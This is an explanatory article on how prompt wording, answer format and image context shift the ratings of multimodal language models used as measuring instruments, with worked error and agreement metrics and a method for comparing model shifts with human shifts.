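# Prompt and context sensitivity of multimodal language models used as measuring instruments, and how to test it against human ratings

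## What does it mean to measure something with a multimodal model?

A multimodal language model takes text and images, and sometimes video or sound, and returns text. Most people use these models to answer questions or describe pictures, but researchers have also begun to use them to produce data. For example, they show the model a photograph of a street, ask how safe the street looks on a scale from 0 to 10, and record the answer for that street. Repeating this for thousands of photographs gives them a variable they can use in a regression or plot on a map. The model then serves the same purpose as a survey, a panel of trained coders or a field inspection, and the usual questions about measuring instruments apply to it.

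Researchers already use multimodal models to measure a variety of things. Law and Roberto (2025), in *Generative Multimodal Models for Social Science*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o label 1,101 satellite and street images to find features of the built environment that contribute to residential segregation in US cities. Howell, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence*, used the same model to estimate poverty and tree cover from 19,480 street-view images of Phoenix. They then studied the legacy of redlining, the denial of mortgage credit to neighbourhoods that 1930s appraisal maps marked as hazardous. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models* analyses text, images and videos that WhatsApp users in roughly 100 Indian locations donated during the 2024 general elections. All three studies use models that take images and text, which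 are called vision-language models (VLMs).

### The parts of a reading

A multimodal model used for measurement receives an item, a question with a scale, and a context, which is everything else in the input. The number or label it returns is the reading. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) separates these parts clearly. The items were about 2,100 English words. The question was how concrete a word is, from 1 to 5, or how easily it calls up a mental image, from 1 to 7, and it ended with the instruction "Answer with only the floating-point number." The context was a white image, random noise, a photograph retrieved for that word, a photograph retrieved for a different word, or no picture at all. Because the question is about the word in general, the picture is incidental context, meaning context that should not affect the answer. A caption, earlier items in the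 same conversation, or a sentence about the purpose of the study can also be incidental.

The model replies in text, so researchers need a rule for turning the reply into a number. Jiang and colleagues took the first number in the reply if it fell within the scale and otherwise discarded the reply. They discarded about 6% of the replies on concreteness. They put every question in five wordings and averaged the valid answers, so each figure in their dataset is a mean of up to five replies, and only 0.2% of the final readings were missing. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, examined 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from eight leading social science journals and found that only four of the papers reported how they extracted the answers from the model's replies. If a model refuses more often on sensitive topics, dropping the refusals biases the data.

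Researchers also have to decide what counts as the item. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (Tan, 2026) used a VLM to score street photographs from five US cities on twelve qualities, such as safety, wealth and greenery, each from 0 to 10 with fixed descriptions at 0, 5 and 10. If the item is the photograph, a second photograph of the same street may well deserve a new score. But for anyone mapping urban change the item is the street, so the second photograph should get the same score unless the street has changed.

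### Repeatability, stability and validity

An instrument is repeatable if the same input gives the same reading. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a *repeatability condition of measurement*. The procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location must stay the same, and the repeats must follow within a short time. The time limit matters for commercial models because the responses behind a model's name can change over time. Tan sent identical requests to Google's gemini-2.5-flash with the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. The repeated scores differed by 0.01 points on average in one batch and by 0.24 in a second batch, which used other photographs. Between the two batches, the same request gave scores 0.58 points apart. Tan therefore compared scores only within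 a batch.

A measurement is stable if the same item gets a similar reading under a different prompt or context. The context shift (Δ) is the change in a reading when the context changes but the item and question stay the same, and drift is the resulting movement in a set of readings. Tan sent twelve questions in a single request, so the context for each question includes the other eleven. Reordering the questions changed the scores by 0.53 points on average, while identical requests in the same batch differed by 0.01. For comparison, two places in the same city differed by 1.19 points on average. A model can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable but still quite unstable, so a study that reports "high reliability" needs to state whether it tested repeatability or stability. JCGM similarly advises listing what changed and what did not when measurements are made under changed conditions.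 Human ratings also shift with context, so a context shift in a model is not necessarily a mistake, and the natural comparison is the size of the human shift.

A measurement is valid if it reflects the property it is supposed to reflect. The American standards for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes, define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. By this definition, a model can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use. For example, its scores may be valid as a measure of perceived safety when comparing districts but invalid as a measure of crime rates.

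Repeatability and stability compare readings only with other readings, so neither tests whether the readings match the property being measured. A program that answers 3 to every question is perfectly repeatable and stable, but it measures nothing. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the comments that about 10,000 baseball fans had written after a game, and asked it to estimate the 0–10 rating each fan had given the day. Over three separate runs, 87% of the estimates were identical and 99.9% were within one point of each other, but on average they were almost one point lower than the fans' own ratings. Hong and colleagues do not regard the gap as plain error, because a fan may give the day a 10 as an overall verdict and then write only about memorable moments, such as trouble with the parking. This is plausible, but if it is right, the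 estimates are better read as measures of what the comments express than of fans' overall verdicts, and more runs would not have revealed that.

A model may also base its answers on something that merely correlates with the property, which Pita (2026) calls a shortcut in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* Suppose a model scores the safety of streets by their trees. Its scores could stay the same however the question is worded, and they would also match human ratings in a city where the leafy streets happen to be the safe ones. Pita concludes that agreement with human coders shows reliability but does not establish validity. In one of Pita's examples, a study of speed-dating transcripts, ChatGPT's and human raters' judgments of romantic attraction correlated more strongly with each other (0.21 to 0.35) than either did with whether the daters exchanged contact details (about 0.12).

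The argument is strongest for properties such as poverty or tree cover, which exist independently of anyone's impression. People's ratings of how safe a street looks are close to being the property itself, although a shortcut that works in one city may still fail in the next. Poverty estimates can be checked against other kinds of evidence. Howell and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's estimates reproduced the effect of redlining on poverty that appears in census survey data. The effect was 0.58 standard deviations in GPT-4o's estimates and 0.64 in the survey data. Few studies go this far. Desai and colleagues found no reported validation for 8 of their 50 tasks and only one kind of evidence for 28 of the other 42.

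How the question defines the concept also matters. Law and Roberto found that GPT-4o's labels had high validity against expert labels when the labels were well defined. In 29 of the tasks that Desai and colleagues examined, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it.

### Measures of error and agreement

Most validation compares readings with reference ratings, the human ratings that serve as the standard. For item i, let mᵢ be the reading and hᵢ the reference rating, with n items in all. The signed error is eᵢ = mᵢ − hᵢ, which is positive when the model overestimates. The common summaries each lose some information:

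- Mean signed error = (1/n) Σ eᵢ. Over- and underestimates cancel, so the mean can be zero when every single reading is wrong.
- Mean absolute error, MAE = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ|. The direction of the errors is lost, and one error of two points counts the same as two errors of one point.
- Root mean square error, RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ eᵢ²]. Large errors weigh more, but direction is lost again, and the single figure mixes constant offset with scatter unless the analyst splits the squared error into parts.
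- Spearman's correlation, ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)], where dᵢ is the difference between an item's rank among the readings and its rank among the reference ratings. (With tied values, one correlates the ranks directly.) Only order counts, so adding a point to every reading changes nothing.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) needs a little more explanation. It is a ratio of variances, and Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive its main forms from a simple model of a score. Let T be the variance of true differences between items, B the variance of constant offsets between raters (for instance between the model and the human average), and N the variance of the remaining noise. Then:

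ICC for absolute agreement = T / (T + B + N)

ICC for consistency = T / (T + N)

The consistency form ignores constant offsets, so a large gap between the two values is a sign of bias. Neither form gives the error in points on the scale. For the same errors, both coefficients are lower when the items are more alike. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent, but warn that no standard threshold exists. Tan's ICC for a single image as a measure of a place averaged 0.58, ranging from 0.40 for pavement condition to 0.80 for greenery.

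### Three items and two models

Suppose that human ratings of three items are 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4, and that two models rate the same items.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 | 4.4, 4.2, 4.0 |
| Mean signed error | +1.0 | 0 |
| MAE | 1.0 | 0.27 |
| RMSE | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | −1 |
| ICC, consistency | 1 | −1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.07 | −3 |

(A ratio of variances cannot really be −3. The sample formula can give such values when there are very few items, and Koo and Li recommend at least 30.)

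The better instrument depends on how the scores will be used. For picking out the highest item, or testing whether one group of items scores above another, Model A gives the correct answer and Model B gives the opposite one. For reporting the average level, Model B is exactly right and Model A is one point too high. Either model can fail when a cut-off is applied. With a threshold of 4.5, people would place no item above the line, but Model A would place all three there. With a threshold of 4.3, Model B flags the right number of items but the wrong item. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* draws the same distinction between ranking faces, which requires only consistency among raters, and selecting them by a fixed score, which requires absolute agreement.

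Model A is better for most research purposes because its error is easy to correct. Subtracting one point from every reading removes all of its error, provided that the offset stays at one point for new items and contexts, which researchers would have to check. Model B's low MAE doesn't show that it can tell the items apart, because a program that returned 4.2 for every item would have an MAE of 0.13, half of Model B's.

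### Error in the reference ratings

All of these calculations treat the human ratings as exact, but a reference rating is usually an average over people who disagree. Jiang and colleagues used concreteness ratings from about 25 people per word. *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables* points out that a mean of 3 on the five-point scale may come from a group in which half chose 1 and half chose 5. Such disagreement is worst in the middle of the scale, and *Beyond concreteness* gives "game" and "side" as examples, since both words have a physical sense and an abstract one.

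Even ordinary disagreement among raters matters when the items are close together. If 25 people rate an item and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the mean is 1/√25 = 0.2 points, which is the distance between neighbouring items in the example above. Another 25 raters might easily put the three items in a different order, and Model A's correlation would no longer be perfect even though the model hadn't changed.

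The effect is larger with fewer raters. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model sorted street images into three safety classes. The classes had a Spearman correlation of 0.122 with individual ratings and 0.258 with the mean rating of each image, although the model's output was the same in both calculations. Averaging removes some of the disagreement between raters, but much of it probably remained because half of the images had five ratings or fewer. The correlation with a well-measured human average may be higher than 0.258, but how much higher is unknown.

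Published studies often give too little detail to judge this. Desai and colleagues found five papers that did not report how well their human coders agreed, and describe a validation sample of 50 posts out of 68,000. More raters would reduce the noise, but the researcher would still have to choose which population to draw them from. Bollen, Higton and Sands (2025), in *Nationally Representative, Locally Misaligned*, compared model assessments of street views in an American city with a national survey and a survey of the city's residents. If two such groups see the same streets differently, the same model ratings will have a different signed error against each group, so the researcher has to decide whose perception the study is meant to measure.

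## How far do readings move when the wording or the surroundings change?

Researchers have tested changes ranging from punctuation to labels pasted across photographs. The resulting shifts in readings range from almost nothing to cases where the model repeats a number printed on the picture. The results have no common unit, because some studies count correct answers, others count unchanged answers, and only a few measure movement in scale points. Most of these experiments had no human raters, and the rest had people judge only one version of each item.

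### Wording and format

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, wrote 61 versions of the instructions that accompany a multiple-choice question about an image or video. The baseline was "Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly." Other versions moved this sentence in front of the question, added spelling mistakes, asked for step-by-step reasoning or offered a $100 tip. *Promptception* tested ten 2024 models, each on up to three benchmarks with answer keys. Eight were open, meaning anyone can download them, and the other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were proprietary.

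Minor changes in phrasing and structure altered accuracy by up to 15% for some prompts and models, but the typical effect was much smaller. Ismithdeen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 15 categories, such as poor grammar or role-play, and calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy within each category. The median was 0.78 percentage points. When they repeated the same prompt with the open models on one benchmark, the standard deviation was below 0.3 points, so the typical effect of rewording was larger than noise.

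The largest drop in accuracy came from a prompt that told the model to act as a careless student who rushes and overlooks visual details. It cut the accuracy of the two proprietary models to about half the baseline. A model that makes mistakes after this instruction is following it, so the drop is hardly evidence of instability.

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to phrasing than open ones. Both proprietary models varied by more than 0.78 points in all 15 categories, whereas most open models did so in only six. However, the smallest open model, InternVL2.5-1B, scored 50.0% on one benchmark with the baseline prompt and averaged 43.6% over the other wordings, excluding extreme values. GPT-4o moved only from 53.5% to 55.5% in the same comparison. The sample included only two proprietary models, both now old, so the results are weak evidence about the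 models researchers use today.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how many readings moved. If a rewording turns 50 correct answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy stays the same although 100 readings have changed. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, therefore also counted how often the answer stayed the same. They tested 22 open VLMs on seven datasets and varied the language and the image separately. In six of the datasets the model compares two pictures and answers "Left" or "Right". Six of their changes leave the correct answer as it was:

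| Change | Example | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | "Which animal has longer fur?" | |
| Instruction instead of question | "State which animal has longer fur." | 88% |
| Shorter question | "Which fur is longer?" | 86% |
| Longer question | "In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur?" | 80% |
| Blurred image | | 89% |
| Image rotated by 90° | | 83% |
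| Brightened image | | 80% |

These percentages are averages over the 22 models and the six two-option datasets. Schmalfuss and colleagues report a calibrated consistency that corrects for chance agreement, c = (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀), where s is the share of unchanged answers and s₀ is the share that random guessing would produce. (A second formula covers values below chance.) Two random guesses between "Left" and "Right" agree half of the time, so s₀ is 0.5 and 80% unchanged answers correspond to a consistency of 0.6. A longer question changed one answer in five, compared with the one in two that random guessing would have changed.

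Rewording the question and altering the picture had effects of about the same size. Another language model wrote the rewordings, so some answers may have changed because the meaning of the question had shifted slightly. Results differed more between VLMs than between the six changes. Across all eleven changes in the study, five of which alter the correct answer, average consistency was 0.71 for InternVL2-40B, 0.31 for the smallest model of the same family and 0.14 for Qwen-VL. The figures for one VLM are therefore little help in predicting how another will behave.

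Neither study used ratings on a scale, which is how most researchers use a model as an instrument. Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment*, did, and they compared the readings with human ratings. They showed the open model Gemma 3 27B 1,281 street-view images of buildings and asked for the condition of each building on a five-point scale from "uninhabitable" to "excellent". Seven people had rated the same images. The only thing that varied was the form of the answer:

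- A number after comments on paint, windows, structure and maintenance gave a Spearman's correlation of 0.77 with the mean human rating.
- A word after the same comments also gave 0.77.
- A single word gave 0.78.
- A single number gave 0.70.

The average human rater correlated at 0.78 with the mean of the other six, and the lowest at 0.74. A researcher who asked the model for a single word would therefore conclude that it was as good as a typical rater, while one who asked for a single number would conclude that it was worse than all seven. Yao and colleagues suggest that the model has more trouble connecting a bare number to a building's condition because a number carries less meaning than a word such as "poor". They did not test this explanation, and the result comes from one model. The result still matters because bare numbers are easy to process and researchers often ask for them, as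 Jiang and colleagues did in their study of word ratings.

Since Spearman's correlation ignores constant offsets, these figures do not show whether the format also raised or lowered the ratings as a whole.

### Agreement between runs

Yao and colleagues also tested three newer proprietary models: GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-Opus-4.6. For each of 143 street-view images, each model chose one label for each of twelve attributes, including safety, walkability, energy efficiency and the period when the house was built. It labelled every image five times, with the twelve questions in a new random order each time. Six people with expertise in architecture labelled 25 of the images.

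| | Same label in two runs | Krippendorff's α between runs | Spearman's ρ with experts | MAE against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 94.1% | 0.979 | 0.800 | 0.423 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 89.6% | 0.956 | 0.842 | 0.327 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 0.940 | 0.798 | 0.390 |

Krippendorff's α measures agreement, corrected for chance. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Among the six experts, α was only 0.635. A given model's readings agreed with each other much better than the experts' ratings did.

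The models' α measures how consistently one model repeats its own labels, while the experts' α measures how well six people agree, so the difference between them is not in itself a reason to prefer the models. A fair comparison would have one expert label the same images several times with the questions in a different order, which Yao and colleagues did not try. The models still reached an α of 0.920 when all 15 runs were pooled, but 30 of the 105 pairs of runs compare a model with itself, and different models may also share errors.

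High agreement between runs is also no evidence that the labels are right. The instructions may have increased that agreement, because they included a rule to "select the most conservative plausible label" when evidence was limited. A model that follows this rule will return the same default label whenever the picture doesn't show the answer, which makes its labels more consistent without adding information.

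The comparison with the experts supports this caution, since it gives no sign that the most consistent model is the most accurate. Claude-Opus-4.6 was the most consistent but had the largest mean absolute error, and Gemini-3.1-Pro was closest to the experts on both measures in the table. The differences are small for a sample of 25 images, so the exact ranking could change with more data. Some of the correlation may also come from pooling twelve attributes, because labels may be higher for some attributes than for others.

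The three models were not perfectly stable either. For GPT-5.4, about one label in seven differed between two runs. Yao and colleagues changed the order in every run, so this figure combines the effect of order with ordinary variation between identical requests. Tan separated the two in a study of street photographs, where reordering caused nearly all of the change.

### Numbers printed on photographs

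Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, put the distracting material in the picture itself. Shalankin printed a label such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on each of 700 street photographs from 14 cities, making six versions of each with the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Six VLMs were then asked to rate the visual appeal of all 4,200 images from 0 to 10. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number someone has been given shifts their later estimate toward it.

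Shalankin summarises the effect with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in readings that goes with the printed number. Let mₖᵢ be the reading for photograph i with label k, m̄ₖ the mean reading for label k, nₖ the number of readings with that label and m̄ the mean of all readings. Then:

η² = Σₖ nₖ(m̄ₖ − m̄)² / Σₖ Σᵢ (mₖᵢ − m̄)²

η² is 0 when the mean reading is the same for every label and 1 when the label alone determines the reading. It ranged from 0.18 for Gemma-4-E4B to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The printed number therefore accounted for 77% of the variation in Qwen3-VL-8B's readings, leaving 23% for differences between 700 streets and everything else. When prompted for a score without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B returned exactly the printed number for every photograph labelled 2, 4, 6 or 8, so within each of those groups its readings did not distinguish one street from another.

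A model with a higher η² can have a smaller shift in points. One model had an η² of 0.63 and an average shift of 1.36 points, while another had an η² of 0.44 and an average shift of 1.60 points. This is because η² also depends on how much the readings vary from one photograph to the next. A model that gives nearly all streets a similar score will have a high η² even if the labels move it only a little. A study that printed only the labels 4 and 6 would also probably find a lower η² than one that printed the whole range from 0 to 10. The shift in points is more useful to a researcher who reports scores. It averaged 0.63 points for Gemma-4-E4B and 2.42 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

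A label also covers part of the photograph, so Shalankin checked whether damage to the image could explain the effect. With one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the labels moved scores by 2.09 points on average, while blur and compression moved them by 0.85. Shalankin reports that the labels had 2.5 times the effect of severe degradation, but this overstates the contrast. The 0.85 average must include much milder damage, because the strongest blur, which made the photographs nearly unrecognisable, lowered scores by 2.15 points on average, about as much as the labels moved them.

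The labels are better evidence against the damage explanation, because they cover nearly the same area whatever number they contain, yet different numbers moved scores in opposite directions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a 0 lowered the score by 3.99 points and an 8 raised it by 3.37. For MiniCPM-V-4, the 0 lowered it by 1.93 and the 8 raised it by 1.04.

The effect of the label "Rate this image as 8/10" cannot be explained only by models treating it as an instruction to follow. When Shalankin tried three other labels on three of the models, "Score: 8/10", which gives no instruction, generally had the strongest effect. "Another person rated this 8/10" generally had the weakest, and a bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. The wording of the label therefore matters, and the results do not show how a model would respond to numbers that occur naturally in a street, such as house numbers or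 prices. They are more worrying for screenshots of hotel listings or restaurant reviews, where a rating may well appear next to the photograph.

### Backgrounds and framing

Even without added text, a photograph usually contains more than the thing the question is about. In *PCRI*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure the effect of this extra material with the Patch Context Robustness Index, which is based on the change in a model's performance between local patches of an image and the full image. They tested 19 models on 15 benchmarks and found that most leading models were brittle to background noise. InternVL2-26B and Qwen2VL-72B were among the few that performed consistently across tasks.

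Many measurement studies have to decide how tightly to crop their images. Yao and colleagues cropped to single buildings for questions about the building's condition, but kept the wider view for attributes such as walkability. A model may answer differently for a cropped patch than for the full image either because the wider view distracts it or because the patch leaves out something the question requires. Nobody can judge walkability from a façade alone, so it is reasonable for a model's answer to change when the street is cropped out.

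Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, avoided this ambiguity by asking seven models for adjectives that describe a general concept, either a breed of cat or dog or a type of food. The prompt either named the breed or food, or included a photograph and said "this cat breed" or "this food category". What the particular animal is doing in a photograph has no bearing on what its breed is like in general. Wang and colleagues kept only photographs whose subject every model had recognised, both in the original and in five edited versions, so failure to identify the subject can't explain a change in the adjectives.

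The photographs changed the descriptions anyway. Averaged over the seven models, the share of physical terms among the most frequent adjectives for animals rose from 16.7% to 32.8%. For food, the share of sensory terms, such as those for taste and texture, fell from 83.6% to 73.2%. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used fewer physical terms for animals when it received a photograph, and the largest Qwen model changed little.

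Wang and colleagues then compared close views of the subject with photographs showing it in a wider scene. They measured the difference between the two sets of adjectives with the total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(w) − Q(w)|, where P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of adjective w in the two sets. For example, if "fluffy" made up 30% of the terms for close views and 20% for wider scenes, "playful" made up 20% and 30%, and all other shares were equal, the distance would be 0.1. To test for significance, they shuffled the close-view and wider-scene labels among the photographs 5,000 times and checked how often the shuffled labels produced a difference at least as large as the real one.

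The difference was significant for 87 of 210 combinations of model and breed (41%) and for 40 of 56 combinations of model and food (71%). Chance would produce about 5%. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the experiment had 30 photographs of each food in each framing but only eight of each breed, so it could detect smaller effects for food. Two photographs with the same framing often led to lists that differed as much as those for a close view and a wider scene, so some of the variation seems to come from the individual photograph rather than its framing.

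As a check, Wang and colleagues replaced "this cat breed" with "this image" in the prompt, so that answers could legitimately reflect differences between photographs. Framing then made a significant difference for 29 of the 30 breeds with one model and for all 30 with another. The models respond to whether the question is about the breed or the image, but the photograph still influences their answers about the breed.

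### Rewording compared with a change of purpose

The studies so far used different models, items and measures, so they can't show whether surroundings generally matter more than wording. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested both on the same questions, but only with text. They asked language models to choose one country from each of the 105 possible pairs of 15 countries. Four of the six questions were subjective and asked which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two asked which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy.

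Trhlik and colleagues varied the deployment context, the larger task the model is carrying out when it makes the choice. The model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or it received the question without any such task. It first reasoned within the task and then chose a country. Every pair appeared in both orders and 20 times in each context.

Trhlik and colleagues also reworded the prompts for Llama-3.3-70B while keeping their meaning. Rewording changed the choices significantly in 3 of 30 tests, each covering one trait within one context. Changing the deployment context did so in 22 of 60 tests, each comparing two contexts for one trait. The two counts are reasonably comparable because they cover the same model, the same six traits and the same kind of statistical test. About 5% of tests come out significant by chance, so one or two of the three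 positive results for rewording could be accidents. Changing the temperature gave 8 significant results in 150 tests, almost exactly what chance would produce.

Significance also depends on the number of choices in each test, so these counts do not show that context had four times the effect of rewording. The change in the gap between the average ranks of Global North and Global South countries measures the size of the effect more directly. Across five models, this gap moved between contexts by an average of 1.9 places out of 15 on the subjective traits and 0.4 places on the two objective traits. The models also differed in how often their choices changed significantly between contexts, from 15 of 60 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

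A second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death, receiving money or curing a disease, and estimated how strongly each model preferred one to another. The rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96, but on average 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio between their estimated values in any context was 2.47 times the smallest. Estimates this stable could be good enough for roughly ranking very different outcomes, but not for measuring how many dollars a model treats as equal to a life.

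Rewording looks like a smaller problem here than changing the surroundings, but that may not hold for images. In PARC, a longer question changed answers as often as a brightened picture did. The deployment contexts were also a much larger change than a typical one, such as adding a sentence about the purpose of a study. In them, the model had a different audience and style, and wrote several hundred words in that style before it chose.

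### Which shifts are errors?

A large shift is an error only if the context should not have mattered. We can't tell this from the size of the shift, but we can sometimes tell from the question. Life expectancy does not depend on who is reading, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices on that trait differed significantly in six of the ten comparisons between contexts, so some of those choices must be wrong. The same reasoning applies to the longer fur readings in PARC, because brightening a photograph does not change the length of the fur.

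A model can also fail by keeping its answer when it should change it. Five of the changes in PARC alter the correct answer. When Schmalfuss and colleagues asked for the animal with shorter fur instead of longer fur, or similarly reversed the question in the other two-option datasets, the models switched their answer in only 57% of cases. When they replaced the correct picture with one that made the other answer correct, the models switched in 50% of cases, which is no better than guessing. An index that only measures how often answers stay the same would count these failures as stability.

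Shifts are harder to judge when the question asks for an impression. A writer might reasonably name different countries as having "better vibes" in a news article and in a Reddit post. People who see "Score: 8/10" on a photograph of a street may also rate the street higher, and a model meant to reproduce human impressions should then shift by the same amount. Shalankin collected no human ratings, so neither the human shift (Δ_H) nor the excess in the 2.42-point average shift can be calculated.

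## How can human ratings show whether a shift is an error?

Researchers can find out how much of a model's shift is an error by testing people with the same change of context. For example, if the change is a number printed on street photographs, they can show people the photographs with and without the number and measure how far their ratings move.

### Subtracting the human shift

The comparison needs four sets of ratings: the model's in contexts A and B, and people's in the same two contexts. Let mᵢ(A) be the model's reading of item i in context A and hᵢ(A) the mean human rating of that item in context A. With n items:

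- Context shift: Δ = (1/n) Σ [mᵢ(B) − mᵢ(A)]
- Human shift: Δ_H = (1/n) Σ [hᵢ(B) − hᵢ(A)]
- Excess shift: Δ − Δ_H

In an invented example, the label "8/10" raises a model's ratings by 2.4 points on average and people's by 0.5, so the excess shift is 1.9 points. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences and use it to separate a policy's effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

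Each subtraction removes whatever is the same in both contexts. The shift is therefore unaffected if a model always rates one point too high, or if a group of human raters is equally generous in both contexts. The reference rating rᵢ also cancels, because the change in signed error is [mᵢ(B) − rᵢ] − [mᵢ(A) − rᵢ] = mᵢ(B) − mᵢ(A). Researchers can also compare the change in an error score such as RMSE, but the reference ratings and the starting offset affect that result.

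People and models have to judge the same items in the same contexts, and a figure from an old experiment is a poor substitute. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measured how much a suggested number shifts the estimates of six language models and found a median shift of about 7 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment found a shift of 20 points in people. Because the human figure comes from a single question and the model figure from many, *Anchors in the Machine* treats the older result only as historical context. The models may be less suggestible than people, or the difference may simply come from the questions.

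The excess shift can also be negative, when a model's ratings move too little. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared ratings of scenarios before and after small rewordings that changed their meaning. GPT-4's ratings moved by 0.42 points on average and people's by 2.20. Both figures are averages of absolute differences, which random noise inflates.

Language models can also react to changes in wording that leave people's answers unchanged, according to a finding cited in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026). Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions and found that the models generally did not reproduce well-known human biases, such as the tendency to agree with whatever a question states (summarised in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, 2026).

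The human shift is a sensible standard for impressions but can be the wrong one for a physical property. In some visual illusions, the surroundings change which of two lines looks longer but not which is longer. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, compared VLMs with 256 people on such pictures, and the models' own answers showed little or none of the human effect. Here the excess shift is negative because people make a mistake that the models mostly do not make.

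### Words rated beside pictures

Jiang and colleagues applied this logic in their study of word ratings, using five small open VLMs with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each context helps to rule out a different explanation:

- **No image and a white image.** The white image has no content, so a difference between these two contexts comes from the mere presence of a picture.
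- **Random noise.** Noise adds visual detail but nothing recognisable.
- **A mismatched photograph.** Jiang and colleagues reassigned the retrieved photographs so that each word got one retrieved for another word. The set of photographs stayed the same, so a difference between mismatched and matched photographs comes from the pairing.
- **A matched photograph.** This came from ImageNet, a research database of labelled pictures, or from Wikimedia Commons. The second source guards against a peculiarity of the first.

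The next table gives the mean signed error for the imagery question, which asks, on a scale from 1 to 7, how easily a word evokes a mental image. The table covers all 2,108 words, and the matched photographs are from ImageNet.

| | No image | White | Noise | Mismatched photo | Matched photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | +0.54 | +0.48 | −1.11 | +0.27 | +1.59 |
| InternVL3 | +0.49 | +0.20 | −1.38 | −0.37 | +0.91 |
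| LLaVA 1.5 | +0.65 | +1.26 | +1.72 | +1.56 | +1.77 |
| Pixtral | +1.55 | −0.10 | +0.41 | +0.35 | +1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.39 | +0.33 | +0.31 | −0.11 | +1.33 |

In four of the models, a matched photograph gave ratings about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher than a mismatched one, so these models respond to whether the picture fits the word, not just to the presence of a photograph. This may be because a fitting picture makes the word seem easy to imagine. In LLaVA 1.5, however, noise raised ratings almost as much as a matched photograph did. Its ratings also barely follow the human ordering of the words, so it is hardly usable as an instrument for this question. Photographs from Wikimedia and ImageNet gave nearly the same results.

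### The same words rated by people

A fitting photograph might make a word seem easier to imagine for people too. To test this, Jiang and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. All spoke English as a first language and lived in one of six mainly English-speaking countries. The researchers took the 500 words in equal numbers from ten bands of the published imagery ratings, ranging from very hard to very easy to picture.

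Each participant rated 100 words, half beside a white image and half beside a photograph from ImageNet. No participant saw the same word twice, so none could repeat an earlier answer. The study collected 5,000 ratings, five for each word in each context. Jiang and colleagues scored these ratings against the published ones in the same way they scored the models' ratings.

| | RMSE, white | RMSE, photo | Rise in RMSE, low-imagery words | Shift in mean rating | Excess shift in mean rating |
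|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.15 | 1.20 | +0.19 | +0.39 | |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 2.03 | +1.08 | +1.15 | +0.75 |
| InternVL3 | 1.20 | 1.43 | +0.55 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 1.93 | 2.26 | +0.44 | +0.51 | +0.11 |
| Pixtral | 1.36 | 2.02 | +1.44 | +1.77 | +1.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.42 | 1.76 | +0.70 | +1.02 | +0.63 |

Low-imagery words are those with a published rating below 4. (Some of the excess shifts differ by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

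People also rated words higher beside a photograph. Their mean signed error rose from +0.25 to +0.64, so the human standard for this task is a shift of about 0.4 points. On a strict reading of the question, even that shift is a mistake, because seeing a photograph of a word does not make the word easier to picture in general. But ordinary careful readers make this mistake too, so replacing human raters with a model adds only the part of the model's shift that exceeds theirs.

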